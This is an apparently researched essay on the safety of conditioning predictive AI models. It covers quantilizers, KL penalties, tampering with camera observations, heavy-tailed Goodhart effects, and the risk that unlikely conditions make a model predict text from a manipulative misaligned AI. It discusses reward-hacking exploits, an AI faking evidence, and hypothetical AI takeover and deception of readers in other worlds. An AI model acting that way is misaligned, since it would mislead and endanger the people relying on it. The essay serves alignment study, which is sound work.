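Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a proposal for safer AI on the same inequality. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If each action a has some hidden cost c(a) that is never negative, then

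average cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average cost of the trusted distribution

A system that picks from the top 10% causes at most ten times as much harm on average as sampling from the trusted distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. This holds whatever the hidden harm is. Taylor also proved that no other system with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. *Explained simply quantilizers* treats this theorem as the important part of the work, since it applies when we know of a policy that is safe on average but can't say what makes it safe.

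Conditioning on success has the same limit, with p in place of q. But a quantilizer ranks actions by expected score, which averages out luck, so its selection affects only which action is chosen.

Quantilization's guarantee depends on hidden effects being mostly bad. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, divides an action's true value into the score the designer wrote down and a hidden remainder. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the remainder can be extremely bad but only moderately good. If it can also be extremely good, the trusted distribution may look harmless only because large benefits cancel large harms. A quantilizer could then keep the harms and lose the benefits, so only plain imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* considers unlimited effects in both directions the right assumption for a fully autonomous general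 system, and leaves open whether there are important tasks where the hidden harms can be extreme but the hidden benefits can't.

Carey tested quantilizers on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game. The score was flawed in the first two, and the third allowed an unwanted trick. In all three, a system trained to maximise the score did badly at the real task. In pinball, for example, it trapped the ball between two bumpers and let it bounce there indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than these systems, but they substantially outperformed simple imitation of human players only with the robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks.

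MIRI also lists repeated decisions as a weakness. If a system picks from the top tenth of options at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of choices can become up to 10^10 (ten billion) times as likely. A user who writes a plan in ten stages, redrawing each until it looks like a top-tenth result, therefore selects far harder than a user who draws ten complete plans and keeps the best, which makes no plan more than ten times as likely.

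### Three ways to ask for a high score

In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks lists three ways to condition a model on high reward:

- Ask for a fixed reward that would be good enough.
- Ask for a reward at some percentile of those seen so far, such as the 95th. This is roughly a quantilizer.
- Weight every possible output by the exponential of its reward, so that a higher reward always counts for more.

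These methods can give very different results. Suppose ordinary episodes of a game score at most 5 points, but in one in a million the player exploits a bug and scores 25. If the user asks for exactly 5, the model never exploits the bug. If the user asks for the top 5%, the exploit becomes at most 20 times as likely, or one in 50,000. Exponential weighting makes it e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as likely relative to an ordinary episode that scored 5, so the model exploits the bug more than 99% of the time. Marks favours the percentile version and is more nervous about exponential weighting, which behaves much like an optimizer.

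A target above anything in the data has no limit of this kind, because Bayes' rule doesn't apply to it. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks*, which adds numerical reward targets to language models such as GPT-2, lists setting targets above the training data as a possible benefit. For example, a user could train a model on rewards of up to 1 and then ask for a reward of 2.

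### Reward as evidence

Exponential weighting is also the ideal result of fine-tuning with a KL penalty, as the first section mentioned. To see why, start from what the developer wants, which is the model π that maximises

average reward − β × D(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the original model and β the weight of the penalty. Let π* be the distribution proportional to π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β), and let Z be the number that we divide by to make its probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the objective gives

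β × log Z − β × D(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change the first term. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best possible model is π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that act over many steps.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this result as a Bayesian update and use that to explain why the penalty is needed. Without it, the model that maximizes reward would produce the highest-scoring text over and over, even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. With an all-or-nothing reward, the update becomes ordinary conditioning. For a chatbot that must never swear, for example, texts with swear words get probability zero and all others keep their relative probabilities.

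The penalty β determines how strongly the evidence selects. If rewards differ by at most R points, no text becomes more than exp(R / β) times as likely as it was before. Halving β therefore squares this limit. With a range of 10 points, the limit is about 22,000 when β is 1 and about 485 million when β is 0.5.

The result describes training that reaches its optimum. Korbak and colleagues stress that a developer can fail either by choosing the wrong target distribution or by approximating the right one badly. They also say that their account doesn't explain some regularities of real training, such as reward rising roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. A later section discusses whether models trained this way still work as predictors.

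### Online decision transformers as a safety proposal

A decision transformer trained on human play can imitate the best players but can't go far beyond them. An online decision transformer keeps learning after this stage by playing new episodes with a high target, adding them to its training data, and training on the mixture. Marks proposed this as a way to improve a model gradually while keeping its behaviour close to that of humans.

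Marks compares the problem to asking for a picture of a cat. Searching for the image that most strongly activates a cat detector produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur, while conditioning an image generator on the caption "cat" produces a normal cat. Similarly, a model that imitates high-scoring people should behave like a person who scored well. If nobody in the data ever knocks over a vase, the model probably won't either, even if breaking one doesn't affect the score. The model also starts out competent, so it has less need to learn by making dangerous mistakes.

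Marks calls these arguments suggestive rather than conclusive, and gives several reasons for doubt. The model may behave strangely in situations unlike its training data. Its internal method may extend human behaviour in ways people don't expect. Deception may differ only slightly from acceptable behaviour, in which case staying close to the data offers little protection. The network may also have learned a goal of its own during training, which conditioning doesn't address. Finally, the method needs people who can already do the task safely, and it is less certain that such people exist for running a power grid than for running a kitchen.

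A commenter on the post objected that a single lucky discovery could ruin the scheme. If exploiting a bug earned an enormous reward in one episode, that would change what counts as a high reward, and the model might start exploiting the bug at once. Marks replied that the program computes the 95th percentile from stored episodes. If there are 10,000 of these and only one contains the exploit, 499 of the top 500 don't contain it. A model that always used the exploit would predict those 499 badly.

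Marks's reply holds for one round of training, but the effect compounds over repeated rounds. Suppose each round replaces the stored episodes with 10,000 new ones from a model that perfectly imitates the previous top 5%. The number of exploits then grows by a factor of about 20 each round until they make up most of the episodes. The first round after the discovery contains about 20 exploits, the next about 400, and the one after that about 8,000.

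The scheme therefore gives people a warning, provided somebody is looking for exploits when there are only 20 in 10,000 episodes. Marks hopes to use human feedback to give bad behaviour a low reward before it becomes common. Marks also suggests always drawing half of the training data from the original human records, which would reduce the factor to about ten per round. That would delay the takeover but not prevent it.

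### When the condition is a report of success

These examples condition on the actual score. A language model is usually conditioned on an observation instead, such as a report of success, and a plan can produce that report without succeeding.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the stolen diamond from the first section to show how this affects planning. The vault is full of protective devices, and people can't work out how to operate them all, so a predictive model forecasts what the camera will show after each of many sequences of actions. The system then carries out the sequence whose predicted footage people would rate highest, and that sequence may tamper with the camera.

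More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible. But sufficiently complicated plans might still make the diamond look safe on every camera, and the owner would be adding cameras to guard against the security system itself. Christiano and colleagues would prefer to train the model to answer questions about whether the footage is genuine. However, people can only provide training answers for cases they understand, and in those cases a model that reports what a person would believe gives the same answers as one that reports the truth.

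How serious this problem is for a conditioned model depends on how rare real success is. Suppose one sequence of actions in a hundred stops an ordinary thief, and one in a million tampers convincingly with the camera. If we draw sequences at random and keep those with good footage, only about one in 10,000 of those we keep involves tampering. A search for the best-looking footage might choose tampering every time, if tampering made the picture slightly clearer. But if the thief is so skilled that only one sequence in a billion stops him, tampering accounts for 99.9% of the good footage, so sampling is hardly safer than searching.

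Tampering also limits how useful the condition is. Tampering produces good footage once in a million draws, so good footage is at least that likely. Conditioning on good footage can therefore multiply the chance of real protection by at most a million, from one in a billion to one in a thousand. Rewriting the request to sound more demanding doesn't raise this limit if tampering satisfies the new condition just as easily.

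Hubinger and colleagues accept that choosing actions directly by their predicted observations would probably require access to the information the model has about the world beyond what the camera shows. They instead look for uses of a predictor that are safe without such access.

### Errors with light and heavy tails

Errors in reports can also vary in size. Let V be the true quality of a plan, X the error in its rating, and U = V + X the rating we see. If we keep only plans with very high ratings, will those plans have high quality or large errors?

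*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether demanding higher ratings keeps improving quality depends on how quickly large rating errors become rare. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose that errors are independent of quality and that quality has no upper limit. If errors have light tails, as in a normal distribution, average quality rises without limit as we demand higher ratings. If errors have sufficiently heavier tails than quality, so that extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, average quality eventually falls back to what it would be with no selection.

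For example, suppose quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a plan has a rating of 10. If errors follow the same distribution, a quality of 5 and an error of 5 are about 72 billion times as likely as a quality of 0 and an error of 10. If the chance of an error above x is instead 1/x² for any x above 1, a quality of 0 and an error of 10 are about 34,000 times as likely as a quality of 5 and an error of 5.

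We can compare the two cases at equal strengths of selection:

| Plans kept, by rating | Average quality with light-tailed errors | Average quality with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Top one in a million | 3.5 | 0.002 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, mild selection helps, but strong selection undoes the benefit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* applies this to asking an AI for alignment research and keeping the proposals that people rate highest. In this model, the method works only if people's rating errors don't have much heavier tails than the quality of the proposals.

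Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, networks that score text in place of human raters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for texts with extreme scores found no score large enough to cause the problem. This is encouraging about those two models, but it is weaker evidence about human readers who have to judge an ambitious plan.

The assumption that errors are independent of quality is also doubtful. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which raters judge very good and very bad plans perfectly but make light-tailed errors about mediocre ones. The ratings are right on average at every level of quality, yet the highest ratings go almost entirely to mediocre plans, because large errors are more common than excellent plans. A response to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* adds that a proposal written to manipulate its readers would cause errors quite unlike random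 noise.

### Whether an effective plan is dangerous whoever wrote it

Some researchers think that a plan for a hard enough goal would be dangerous even if the report is accurate and the plan really works. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans anyone could write down that would achieve something far beyond human ability, such as inventing software that runs a copy of a human brain at high speed. The essay argues that carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone, because success requires knowledge and abilities that are also enough to do great harm, and because a plan is more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes anyone who might interfere.

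On this view, the danger of a plan doesn't depend on who wrote it. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argues that the danger comes from sequences of actions that push the world into a hard-to-reach state, rather than from anything special about agents. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* makes the same argument about an oracle that only writes plans for people to carry out. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued similarly in 2021 that AI systems better than people at alignment research would be dangerous because the work itself is powerful.

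One reply is that hard problems differ. A comment on *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe* disputes a chess example from Nate Soares of MIRI. A program can choose very strong moves without trying to avoid being switched off, because its optimization stays within the game. The commenter thinks scientific research could work the same way, if developers select results for their scientific value rather than their effects on the world. This seems right for a mathematical proof, since seizing resources doesn't make an invalid proof valid. It is less convincing for a plan to build something, because resources help with that.

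The other reply is that a predictive model doesn't draw from all the plans that anyone could write down. It draws from plans like those that people do write, and very few of these would kill everyone. The 1/p limit shows how far this protects us. Suppose one human plan in 100 million is catastrophic, and assume the worst case, in which every catastrophic plan achieves the goal. The outcome depends on how often ordinary plans achieve it:

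| How often ordinary plans succeed | Strength of selection | Share of successful plans that are catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 10 bits | 0.001% |
| One in 100 million | 26 bits | 50% |
| One in a trillion | 27 bits | 99.99% |

At 10 bits of selection, the sampled plan is almost certainly one that an ordinary person might have written and carried out. MIRI's conclusion applies once ordinary plans succeed less often than catastrophic plans appear, which happens at about 26 bits in this example. That threshold is higher if catastrophic plans are rarer or less reliable.

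Nobody knows the true frequency of catastrophic plans, so a user can't work out from these figures exactly where to stop. The figures are still a reason to check how often people succeed at the task. If one person in a thousand does, the selection is mild, and a success probably came from somebody competent or lucky. When nobody has ever succeeded, the user doesn't know how strong the condition is, and the few successes the model can generate may look nothing like what people have done.

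## Why an unlikely success can point to a misaligned AI author

When a model predicts a plan, it also predicts who wrote it. Conditioning on a good outcome therefore affects both the plan and the author that the model predicts. If people rarely achieve that outcome, conditioning on it can make an AI author more likely.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game most likely came from exceptional human players. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a machine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one human game in a million reaches a certain standard. If a tenth of the games recorded in 2022 were between machines, and half of those reached the standard, then machine games of that standard outnumbered human ones by about 56,000 to one. If no machine could play that well in 1990, every game of the same standard that year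 was played by humans.

Hubinger and colleagues worry about asking a predictive model for a full solution to the alignment problem, published within a year. People are very unlikely to produce one that quickly, so a good predictor has to compare that explanation with other unlikely ones. One is that a misaligned AI wrote the "solution" to influence its readers. If the model gives most of the probability to that explanation, it will write what such an AI would write, and the user will receive a convincing paper designed to mislead.

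This can happen even if the predictor has no bad intentions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between honestly predicting what agents will do and being an agent that chooses its predictions for their effects. A model that only predicts honestly can still produce manipulative text if it correctly infers that the author is a manipulator.

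### What the predictor has to know

A model can predict a manipulative AI author even if its training data contains nothing written by one. If it has read about AI, it can give some probability to the possibility that a superintelligent AI wrote part of its data, or that somebody will have built one by the date it is asked to predict. That probability rises when the model is given a condition that such an AI would meet more easily than people would. Suppose the model starts with odds of one in a thousand and the condition multiplies them by 20. About 2% of its outputs will then be predictions of what a superintelligent manipulator would write, even if none exists. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that we should expect models to predict malign superintelligent AIs before anyone has built one.

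The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent. It only has to understand that superintelligent AIs could exist and might try to do dangerous things, which people already understand. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a human alignment researcher who tries to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. It would be foolish to trust this researcher's advice, even though the researcher has only human abilities. They think hundreds of such researchers could pose a real threat to humanity's survival.

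*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) gives a reason to doubt the most extreme version of this. Its example is a model that treats its text as a story about a superintelligent AI and continues it. A human author can describe how the AI takes over the world of the story but doesn't know how to take over the real one, so a model that imitates the author well won't be able to do it either. This is a strong reply when the model is predicting a human storyteller. But if the model is predicting the AI itself, the limit is the model's own ability, and putting a subtle flaw into a research paper takes far less ability than taking over the world.

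### Why a manipulative AI would write for another world

The oddest step in the argument is the motive. The manipulative AI exists only in the world that the model predicts, and the people who read its text are outside that world. Lucassen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, suggest several reasons why it might still write for them:

- It may suspect that it is in a simulation, however realistic its surroundings are.
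- It may practise evidential cooperation in large worlds. This is the idea that an agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents elsewhere choose, so that they can all gain by acting as if they had made an agreement.
- It may reason as in counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment about whether to pay a cost now because a policy of paying would have earned a reward had a coin landed the other way. An AI that accepts such bargains might give something up in its own world to gain influence in worlds where it doesn't exist.

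One example is an AI that has secretly taken over its world. It has whole galaxies of resources, so it can easily spare a thousand years to have people produce fake alignment research. If people in another world ask a model to predict a thousand years of alignment research, they will get this AI's fake research, and they may use it to build an AI.

A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn's proposal to predict a textbook from the year 4000, had raised the same worry earlier. The commenter feared that an AI might already have taken over the predicted world and be putting it through "weird dances" so that people in our world would simulate it. Jermyn asked why that was more likely than people happening to do something odd.

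In some cases, a misaligned AI could mislead people in other worlds without caring about those worlds. It might publish a flawed alignment solution to fool people in its own world, and the same text would fool readers elsewhere. But this only applies to conditions that the AI has some reason to meet in its own world.

### How rare a condition can be

Lucassen and colleagues turn the argument into a simple calculation. Let n be the model's prior probability of a natural world, in which no manipulative AI produced the text, and let c be the chance of the condition in such a world. They assume that a manipulative AI knows which conditions people in other worlds will set and meets them with a probability of about 1. There are then two ways for the condition to come true. It happens naturally with probability nc, and through manipulation with probability 1 − n. By Bayes' rule,

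P(natural | condition) = nc / (nc + 1 − n)

Suppose the model starts out 99.9% sure that the world is natural:

| Chance of the condition in a natural world (c) | Probability that the world is natural, given the condition | Simulation risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 91% |

The simulation risk is the chance that the output is a prediction of what a manipulative AI would write. It reaches one half when the condition is about as rare as manipulative AIs are. This is the worst case, because the AI always meets the condition, so conditioning multiplies the AI's probability by 1/p, the largest factor possible when the condition has probability p.

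Hubinger and colleagues describe the same point as a limit on how safe a condition can be. A user might try to exclude manipulative AIs by conditioning on events that slow AI research. But a manipulative AI that already exists could fake reports of those events, so no such condition can bring the risk below the model's probability that one already exists. They think this probability could be quite high by the time anyone has a powerful enough predictor, if only because nobody knows exactly what other laboratories have built. When a user asks the model to predict further ahead, less unlikely conditions can also point to a manipulative AI.

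Both n and c are the model's probabilities, and a user may guess them wrongly. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a user who conditions on a nuclear war, which would set AI research back. The user thinks such a war isn't very unlikely, but the model may have learned enough about international politics to consider it extremely unlikely, which would put the condition below the floor.

The user can also underestimate how likely the condition is. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model conditioned on an unexpectedly good piece of alignment research might predict a world where the whole field is further along than it really is. If this raises the condition's probability from the user's estimate of one in 10,000 to one in 500, the probability of a natural world rises from 9% to 67%.

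How much risk is worth taking depends on the alternatives. The odds that the world is natural after conditioning are c × n / (1 − n). Lucassen and colleagues advise against any condition that leaves these odds below the odds of succeeding in some other way, which gives a lower limit for c:

c > odds of a manipulative AI × odds of success by other means

If the odds of a manipulative AI are about one to 999, the limit is about one in 1,000 when another approach has a 50% chance of success, about one in 110 when it has a 90% chance, and about one in 9,000 when it has a 10% chance. Lucassen and colleagues recommend staying well above the limit, because a user near it needs extraordinary confidence in both probabilities. One important alternative is to stop asking, which becomes the better choice as the outlook in the real world improves, so a user who follows the rule will eventually stop.

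### When the AI may fail to fake the condition

The assumption that a manipulative AI always meets the condition does a lot of work in this calculation. If it does so only with probability s, the formula becomes

P(natural | condition) = nc / (nc + (1 − n)s)

If s is 1%, a condition with a probability of one in 10,000 leaves a 91% chance of a natural world instead of 9%, because the floor drops by a factor of 100, to about one in 100,000. If s is smaller than c, meeting the condition is even evidence against a manipulative AI. Hubinger and colleagues also note that the floor falls when faking is less certain.

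A reader of the post by Lucassen and colleagues suggested lowering s deliberately. If users choose at random among ten equally good conditions, the AI can't know which one to fake and will guess right at most one time in ten. Someone replied with an example of four mutually exclusive conditions, each with a probability of 1/8 in a natural world. The AI guesses the chosen condition one time in four, so seeing that condition met doubles the odds of manipulation. But the condition "one of these four things happens" has a probability of 1/2 in a natural world, and seeing it met also doubles the odds. Choosing at random is therefore no better than openly setting the weaker condition. The person who replied still wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up the idea.

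A better reason to expect a low s is that the AI may not bother. It would need to care about readers in other worlds, expect them to use predictive models, and think their particular request worth answering. This is plausible for a request for an alignment solution, because a manipulator would like people to trust its designs. It is far-fetched for the headline about a bakery that doubled its sales. One baker in 23 also meets that condition naturally, so the simulation risk for that request is negligible. The risk is concentrated in very ambitious requests that are also useful to a manipulator.

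### Predicting a success or attempting it

Instead of asking a model to predict that a plan succeeded, people can carry the plan out. Lucassen and colleagues compare the two options. They assume that our own world is natural, since otherwise we have lost already. They also assume that a genuine text leads to success and a manipulative one to complete failure. An attempt then succeeds with probability c, and predicting is better when

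nc / (nc + 1 − n) > c

Dividing by c and rearranging gives n > 1 / (2 − c). For a plan with almost no chance of success, predicting is better if the model assigns a natural world a probability above one half. With a 90% chance of success, n has to be above 91%. Predicting is therefore most attractive for plans that are unlikely to succeed. In 2022, Lucassen and colleagues thought predicting was probably the better choice for alignment research, unless someone found a really good plan or the model needed training data recent enough to push n below one half.

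They then consider a plan with an easy step, which succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard step, which succeeds 10% of the time. With n at 0.9, their formulas give these results:

| Approach | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Predict both steps together | 45% |
| Attempt the easy step and predict the hard one | 43% |
| Predict each step separately | 42% |
| Attempt both steps | 9% |
| Predict the easy step and attempt the hard one | 9% |

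Including the easy step in the request makes sense even though people could probably do it themselves. It lowers the probability of the condition only from 10% to 9%, which adds little suspicion, while people attempting the step themselves would fail one time in ten.

If both steps are hard, it is better to predict them separately. When each has a 10% chance, predicting them together succeeds 8% of the time, and predicting them separately succeeds 22% of the time. At this value of n, separate predictions are better whenever the two chances add up to less than about 0.89.

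These comparisons favour prediction in two ways. They count a failed attempt as no better than a manipulative text, although people can often learn from a failure and try again. They also count every genuine text as a success, which is reasonable for a proof but not for a business plan that may have worked by luck. Lucassen and colleagues point out that users can collect only text from a predicted world, so they can't obtain a political victory or a researcher's unwritten skill.

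### Long predicted spans and repeated requests

Even a very mild condition is dangerous if the model has to predict far enough ahead. Lucassen and colleagues describe a second source of simulation risk, in which somebody in the predicted world builds a manipulative AI before the text is written. If a user asks for a thousand years of history with hardly any conditions, the predicted people will probably build a misaligned AI at some point, and it will then control the rest of the output. Asking for only ten years of history might be fine.

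Suppose there is a 1% chance in each predicted year that a manipulative AI arises. After ten years, the chance that the world is still natural has fallen from 99.9% to about 90%. If the condition concerns only the final text, an AI that arises late can meet it as easily as one that arises early. For a condition with a probability of one in 100, the probability that the text is genuine then drops from 91% to about 9%.

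A longer span can be safer than a short one, because people need time to do the work. Suppose their chance of solving the problem is 1% in ten years, 20% in fifty and 50% in two hundred. The probability that a reported solution is genuine is then 9% for ten years, 23% for fifty and 7% for two hundred. In this example, giving the predicted researchers more time helps at first, but eventually the chance of a manipulative AI grows faster than the chance of a solution.

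A user might hope to avoid predicting a long span by predicting one year of research, pasting the result into the prompt as if it existed today, and asking for another year. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this makes the condition less likely each time, since a year of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year. If each addition is a one-in-100 event, two have a combined probability of one in 10,000. In the first table, the second addition lowers the probability of a natural world from 91% to 9%. The effect has a limit, because at some point the model will correctly attribute the research to a predictive model like itself, but it may not treat that other model as safe.

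Asking repeatedly also raises the risk. If each output independently has a 9% chance of being manipulative, ten outputs have a 61% chance of including at least one manipulative text. But the outputs may not be independent from the user's point of view. The model may assign a probability of either 0 or 1 to a manipulative AI existing, with the 9% expressing only the user's uncertainty about which. Ten outputs are then no riskier than one, because either all of them are manipulative or none are. Lucassen and colleagues point out that a manipulative AI could keep the model from settling on either value by leaving no trace of itself on the internet. The outputs would then vary, and a user who asked often enough would eventually get a manipulative one.

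### When the model suspects that its data are simulated

A related worry is that the manipulator could be outside the predicted world, rather than in it with the researchers. If a model assigns high probability to its training data having come from a simulation, it may predict that whoever runs the simulation will suddenly change it. Those who run the simulation could then make the model predict almost anything. Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture, after anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions about the world from the fact that one is in a position to observe it.

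A predictive model might assign a high probability to being in a simulation for either of two reasons. The probability might be high from the start, for example because a future malign AI would have a motive to run many simulations of this model. Or an unlikely condition might raise it. If a user conditions on a lucky result from a random number generator, the model may treat it as likely that somebody arranged the result.

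The idea comes from a debate about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that some of these programs might contain intelligent beings who reproduce our data in order to influence the predictions. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu explains their motive. If the simplest way to predict a person is to simulate another universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, those inhabitants can change their simulation to affect what we do. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi argues that the same conclusion follows from a more general argument that doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction.

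Cohen and Hutter reply that the hypothesis is needlessly complicated. The beings don't know which data a predictor is being fitted to, so they have to choose at random among worlds that are important and easy to exploit. A hypothesis in which the data come directly from a random world of that kind, without the beings, is simpler and fits the data equally well. Including the beings also doesn't make it easier to specify where in the world the data come from, because the beings face the same difficulty. Cohen and Hutter add that if the beings' involvement really were the simplest explanation, we ought to believe the same about our own lives.

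Others doubt that the scheme is feasible. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the beings would need to know the ideal predictor's predictions, which no computer program can calculate. The objection has less force for a trained network, which others could copy and run. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) still has many reservations but gives the argument some credence, because Solomonoff induction doesn't account for being run on a computer, a mistake that somebody might exploit.

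In practice, what matters is what a trained model has learned to predict, and Hubinger and colleagues contrast two possibilities. The model might predict what a specific physical process will record, such as the text that certain websites publish and a developer then collects. Such a model would ignore simulated websites, because they are different websites. Or the model might base its predictions on any stream of data, anywhere, that matches what it has seen, including simulated streams. They suspect that the second kind of model is simpler to learn, and they think ruling it out will probably require looking inside the network.

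Careful wording can't solve this problem, because anything a user conditions on could also happen in a simulation. This puts a second limit on how unlikely a condition can safely be, and this limit doesn't depend on the date. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a simulation whose operators will meet any condition. Conditions less likely than that point to the simulation even if the user asks about 1950, long before anyone could have built a manipulative AI. Lucassen and colleagues leave this risk out of their calculation by assuming that the model can't consider such hypotheses.

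### From an AI author to a manipulative one

The chess example shows that a very strong performance can be evidence of a machine, but not that the machine is manipulative, since the machines that play superb chess aren't trying to manipulate anyone. For a manipulative AI to be the likely author, it has to be a more probable explanation for the success than either a benign AI or a person.

We can add benign AIs to the calculation. Suppose the model gives a 1% chance to a world with a capable and well-intentioned AI that would meet the condition half the time, and a 0.1% chance to a world with a manipulative AI that would always meet it. In all other worlds, people meet it one time in 10,000.

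| Author | Prior probability | Chance of meeting the condition | Share of texts that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 0.01% | 2% |
| Benign AI | 1% | 50% | 82% |
| Manipulative AI | 0.1% | 100% | 16% |

Including the benign AI lowers the manipulative AI's share of these texts from 91% to 16%. That share hardly changes if the condition becomes even harder for people to meet. Once people are very unlikely to have written the text, the risk depends on the model's estimate of how common manipulative AIs are compared with equally capable benign ones. A 16% risk is still far too high for a text that could cause a catastrophe.

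The text could also come from one of the many people who announce solutions that don't work, or from someone writing fiction or parody. Hubinger and colleagues add that a model may treat a very unlikely observation as a prompt, because its training data will probably include prompts and their outputs. It might then continue the prompt, which is useless but not dangerous.

These harmless explanations offer less protection than they seem to, because users want to rule them out. Extra observations, such as the cryptographically signed endorsements that Hubinger and colleagues suggest, help to exclude jokes and mistakes. But a powerful manipulator could fake them all, and each one makes the condition less likely to be met in a natural world. Once a user has ruled out every harmless explanation for an impossibly good paper, the remaining explanation may be that a misaligned AI wrote it.

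### Whether a real predictor would reason this way

The calculation assumes that a model compares explanations of its text, including ones with hidden actors, and weighs them roughly by Bayes' rule. A reader of *Conditioning Generative Models* doubted that a model would simulate worlds. The reader argued that the AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold, and that a superhuman language model might likewise predict text directly. Jermyn replied that the word "simulation" was meant loosely, and that the model only has to predict observations as if they came from a simulated world.

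That answers the objection about computing power, but a model could make good predictions in most cases without considering a hidden AI. Hubinger and colleagues expect a model to represent an author's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant parts of the world, and an AI that secretly controls events would be a very distant cause of the text. They also set aside the possibility that a language model is a loose collection of heuristics (rules of thumb), because they doubt that such a model could reach human-level ability on other tasks, where predicting people means predicting how they plan. The argument therefore applies mainly to models that are good at tracing text back to its causes, since the others will fail in less sinister ways.

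The model's prior also matters. In the discussion of his proposal, Jermyn objected that a network learns its prior from an enormous amount of text, and that there is no reason for it to favor the shortest description of the world the way Solomonoff induction does. His objection weakens the case for exotic simulators, but it counts less against a manipulative AI in the predicted world, because people write a great deal about that possibility.

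Some current work on safe predictors does not rule out a hidden manipulator. Bengio and colleagues propose a model that treats most text as evidence that somebody made a claim, and infers separately whether the claim is true. They note that a model could produce dangerous output if it explains its data through a hidden strategic actor. They argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which training is unlikely to produce by accident. But they measure these errors against the ideal Bayesian answer, and they leave open whether that answer recognises the relevant dangers. If the data do point to a manipulative author, a more accurate predictor will be more likely to predict one.

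### Safe only where the world was already safe

Hubinger and colleagues conclude from this argument that asking a model what researchers will write in the future is probably safe if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist then, but dangerous if they are likely to. As they put it, "we're only safe if we were already going to be safe". They think the method does nothing to reduce the overall risk from AI unless users can find conditions that change this.

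This is too pessimistic in one respect, because a predicted world only has to produce a correct text, whereas people in the real world also have to act on it in time. Lucassen and colleagues point out that a plan which solves alignment on paper but ruins any chance of using the solution would be terrible in reality but excellent in a prediction. Suppose researchers write down a solution in year five, nobody adopts it, and a misaligned AI takes over in year ten. A user could safely predict the first five years of that future and then use the solution.

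Lucassen and colleagues also see an opportunity, because simulation risk was still very small when they wrote, as hardly anyone was using models this way. People could accept a little of it in exchange for a larger reduction in other risks, such as running out of time. How long that opportunity lasts depends on n. As AI systems improve, a model should assign a higher probability to a powerful AI already existing, so the same request becomes riskier each year.

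## What language models infer from a condition

Before a model can predict a manipulative AI, it must infer from the condition what kind of author would have written such a text. Hubinger and colleagues ran a few informal tests on GPT-3.5 for signs of this inference. Later studies have measured parts of the inference more carefully, though mostly for other reasons.

### The tests on GPT-3.5

The first section described how GPT-3.5 produced text announcing a full solution to the alignment problem only when the title included the label "ARC Technical Report". Adding a few words about the source changed which document the model predicted. Hubinger and colleagues say that each sample was their first attempt. They earlier used a future date instead of the label, but removed that example after further tests convinced them that its effect wasn't clearly real.

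When told to write from a future date, GPT-3.5 still tended to use "today" to mean the actual present. When asked whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic, it often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, as if it treated text from the future as fiction.

But its other answers were erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It accepted a July-dated report of snow in New York, and a report on midterm elections dated to years without any. Hubinger and colleagues therefore only weakly believed that the model treats text about the future as fiction.

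In another test, GPT-3.5 wrote a short essay called "The future of AI" and ended it with the sentence "This article was written by an AI writer." Hubinger and colleagues take this to mean that, by the end of the essay, the model assigned most of the probability to an AI author. When the sentence about the author came at the start, the model named somebody called Sophia. The difference may have arisen because the finished essay looked machine-made, or because only AI-written articles end with a sentence like that.

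This is weak evidence. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, which may have biased it towards calling itself an AI, and the researchers got different outputs when they repeated the test later.

### Harmless misreadings

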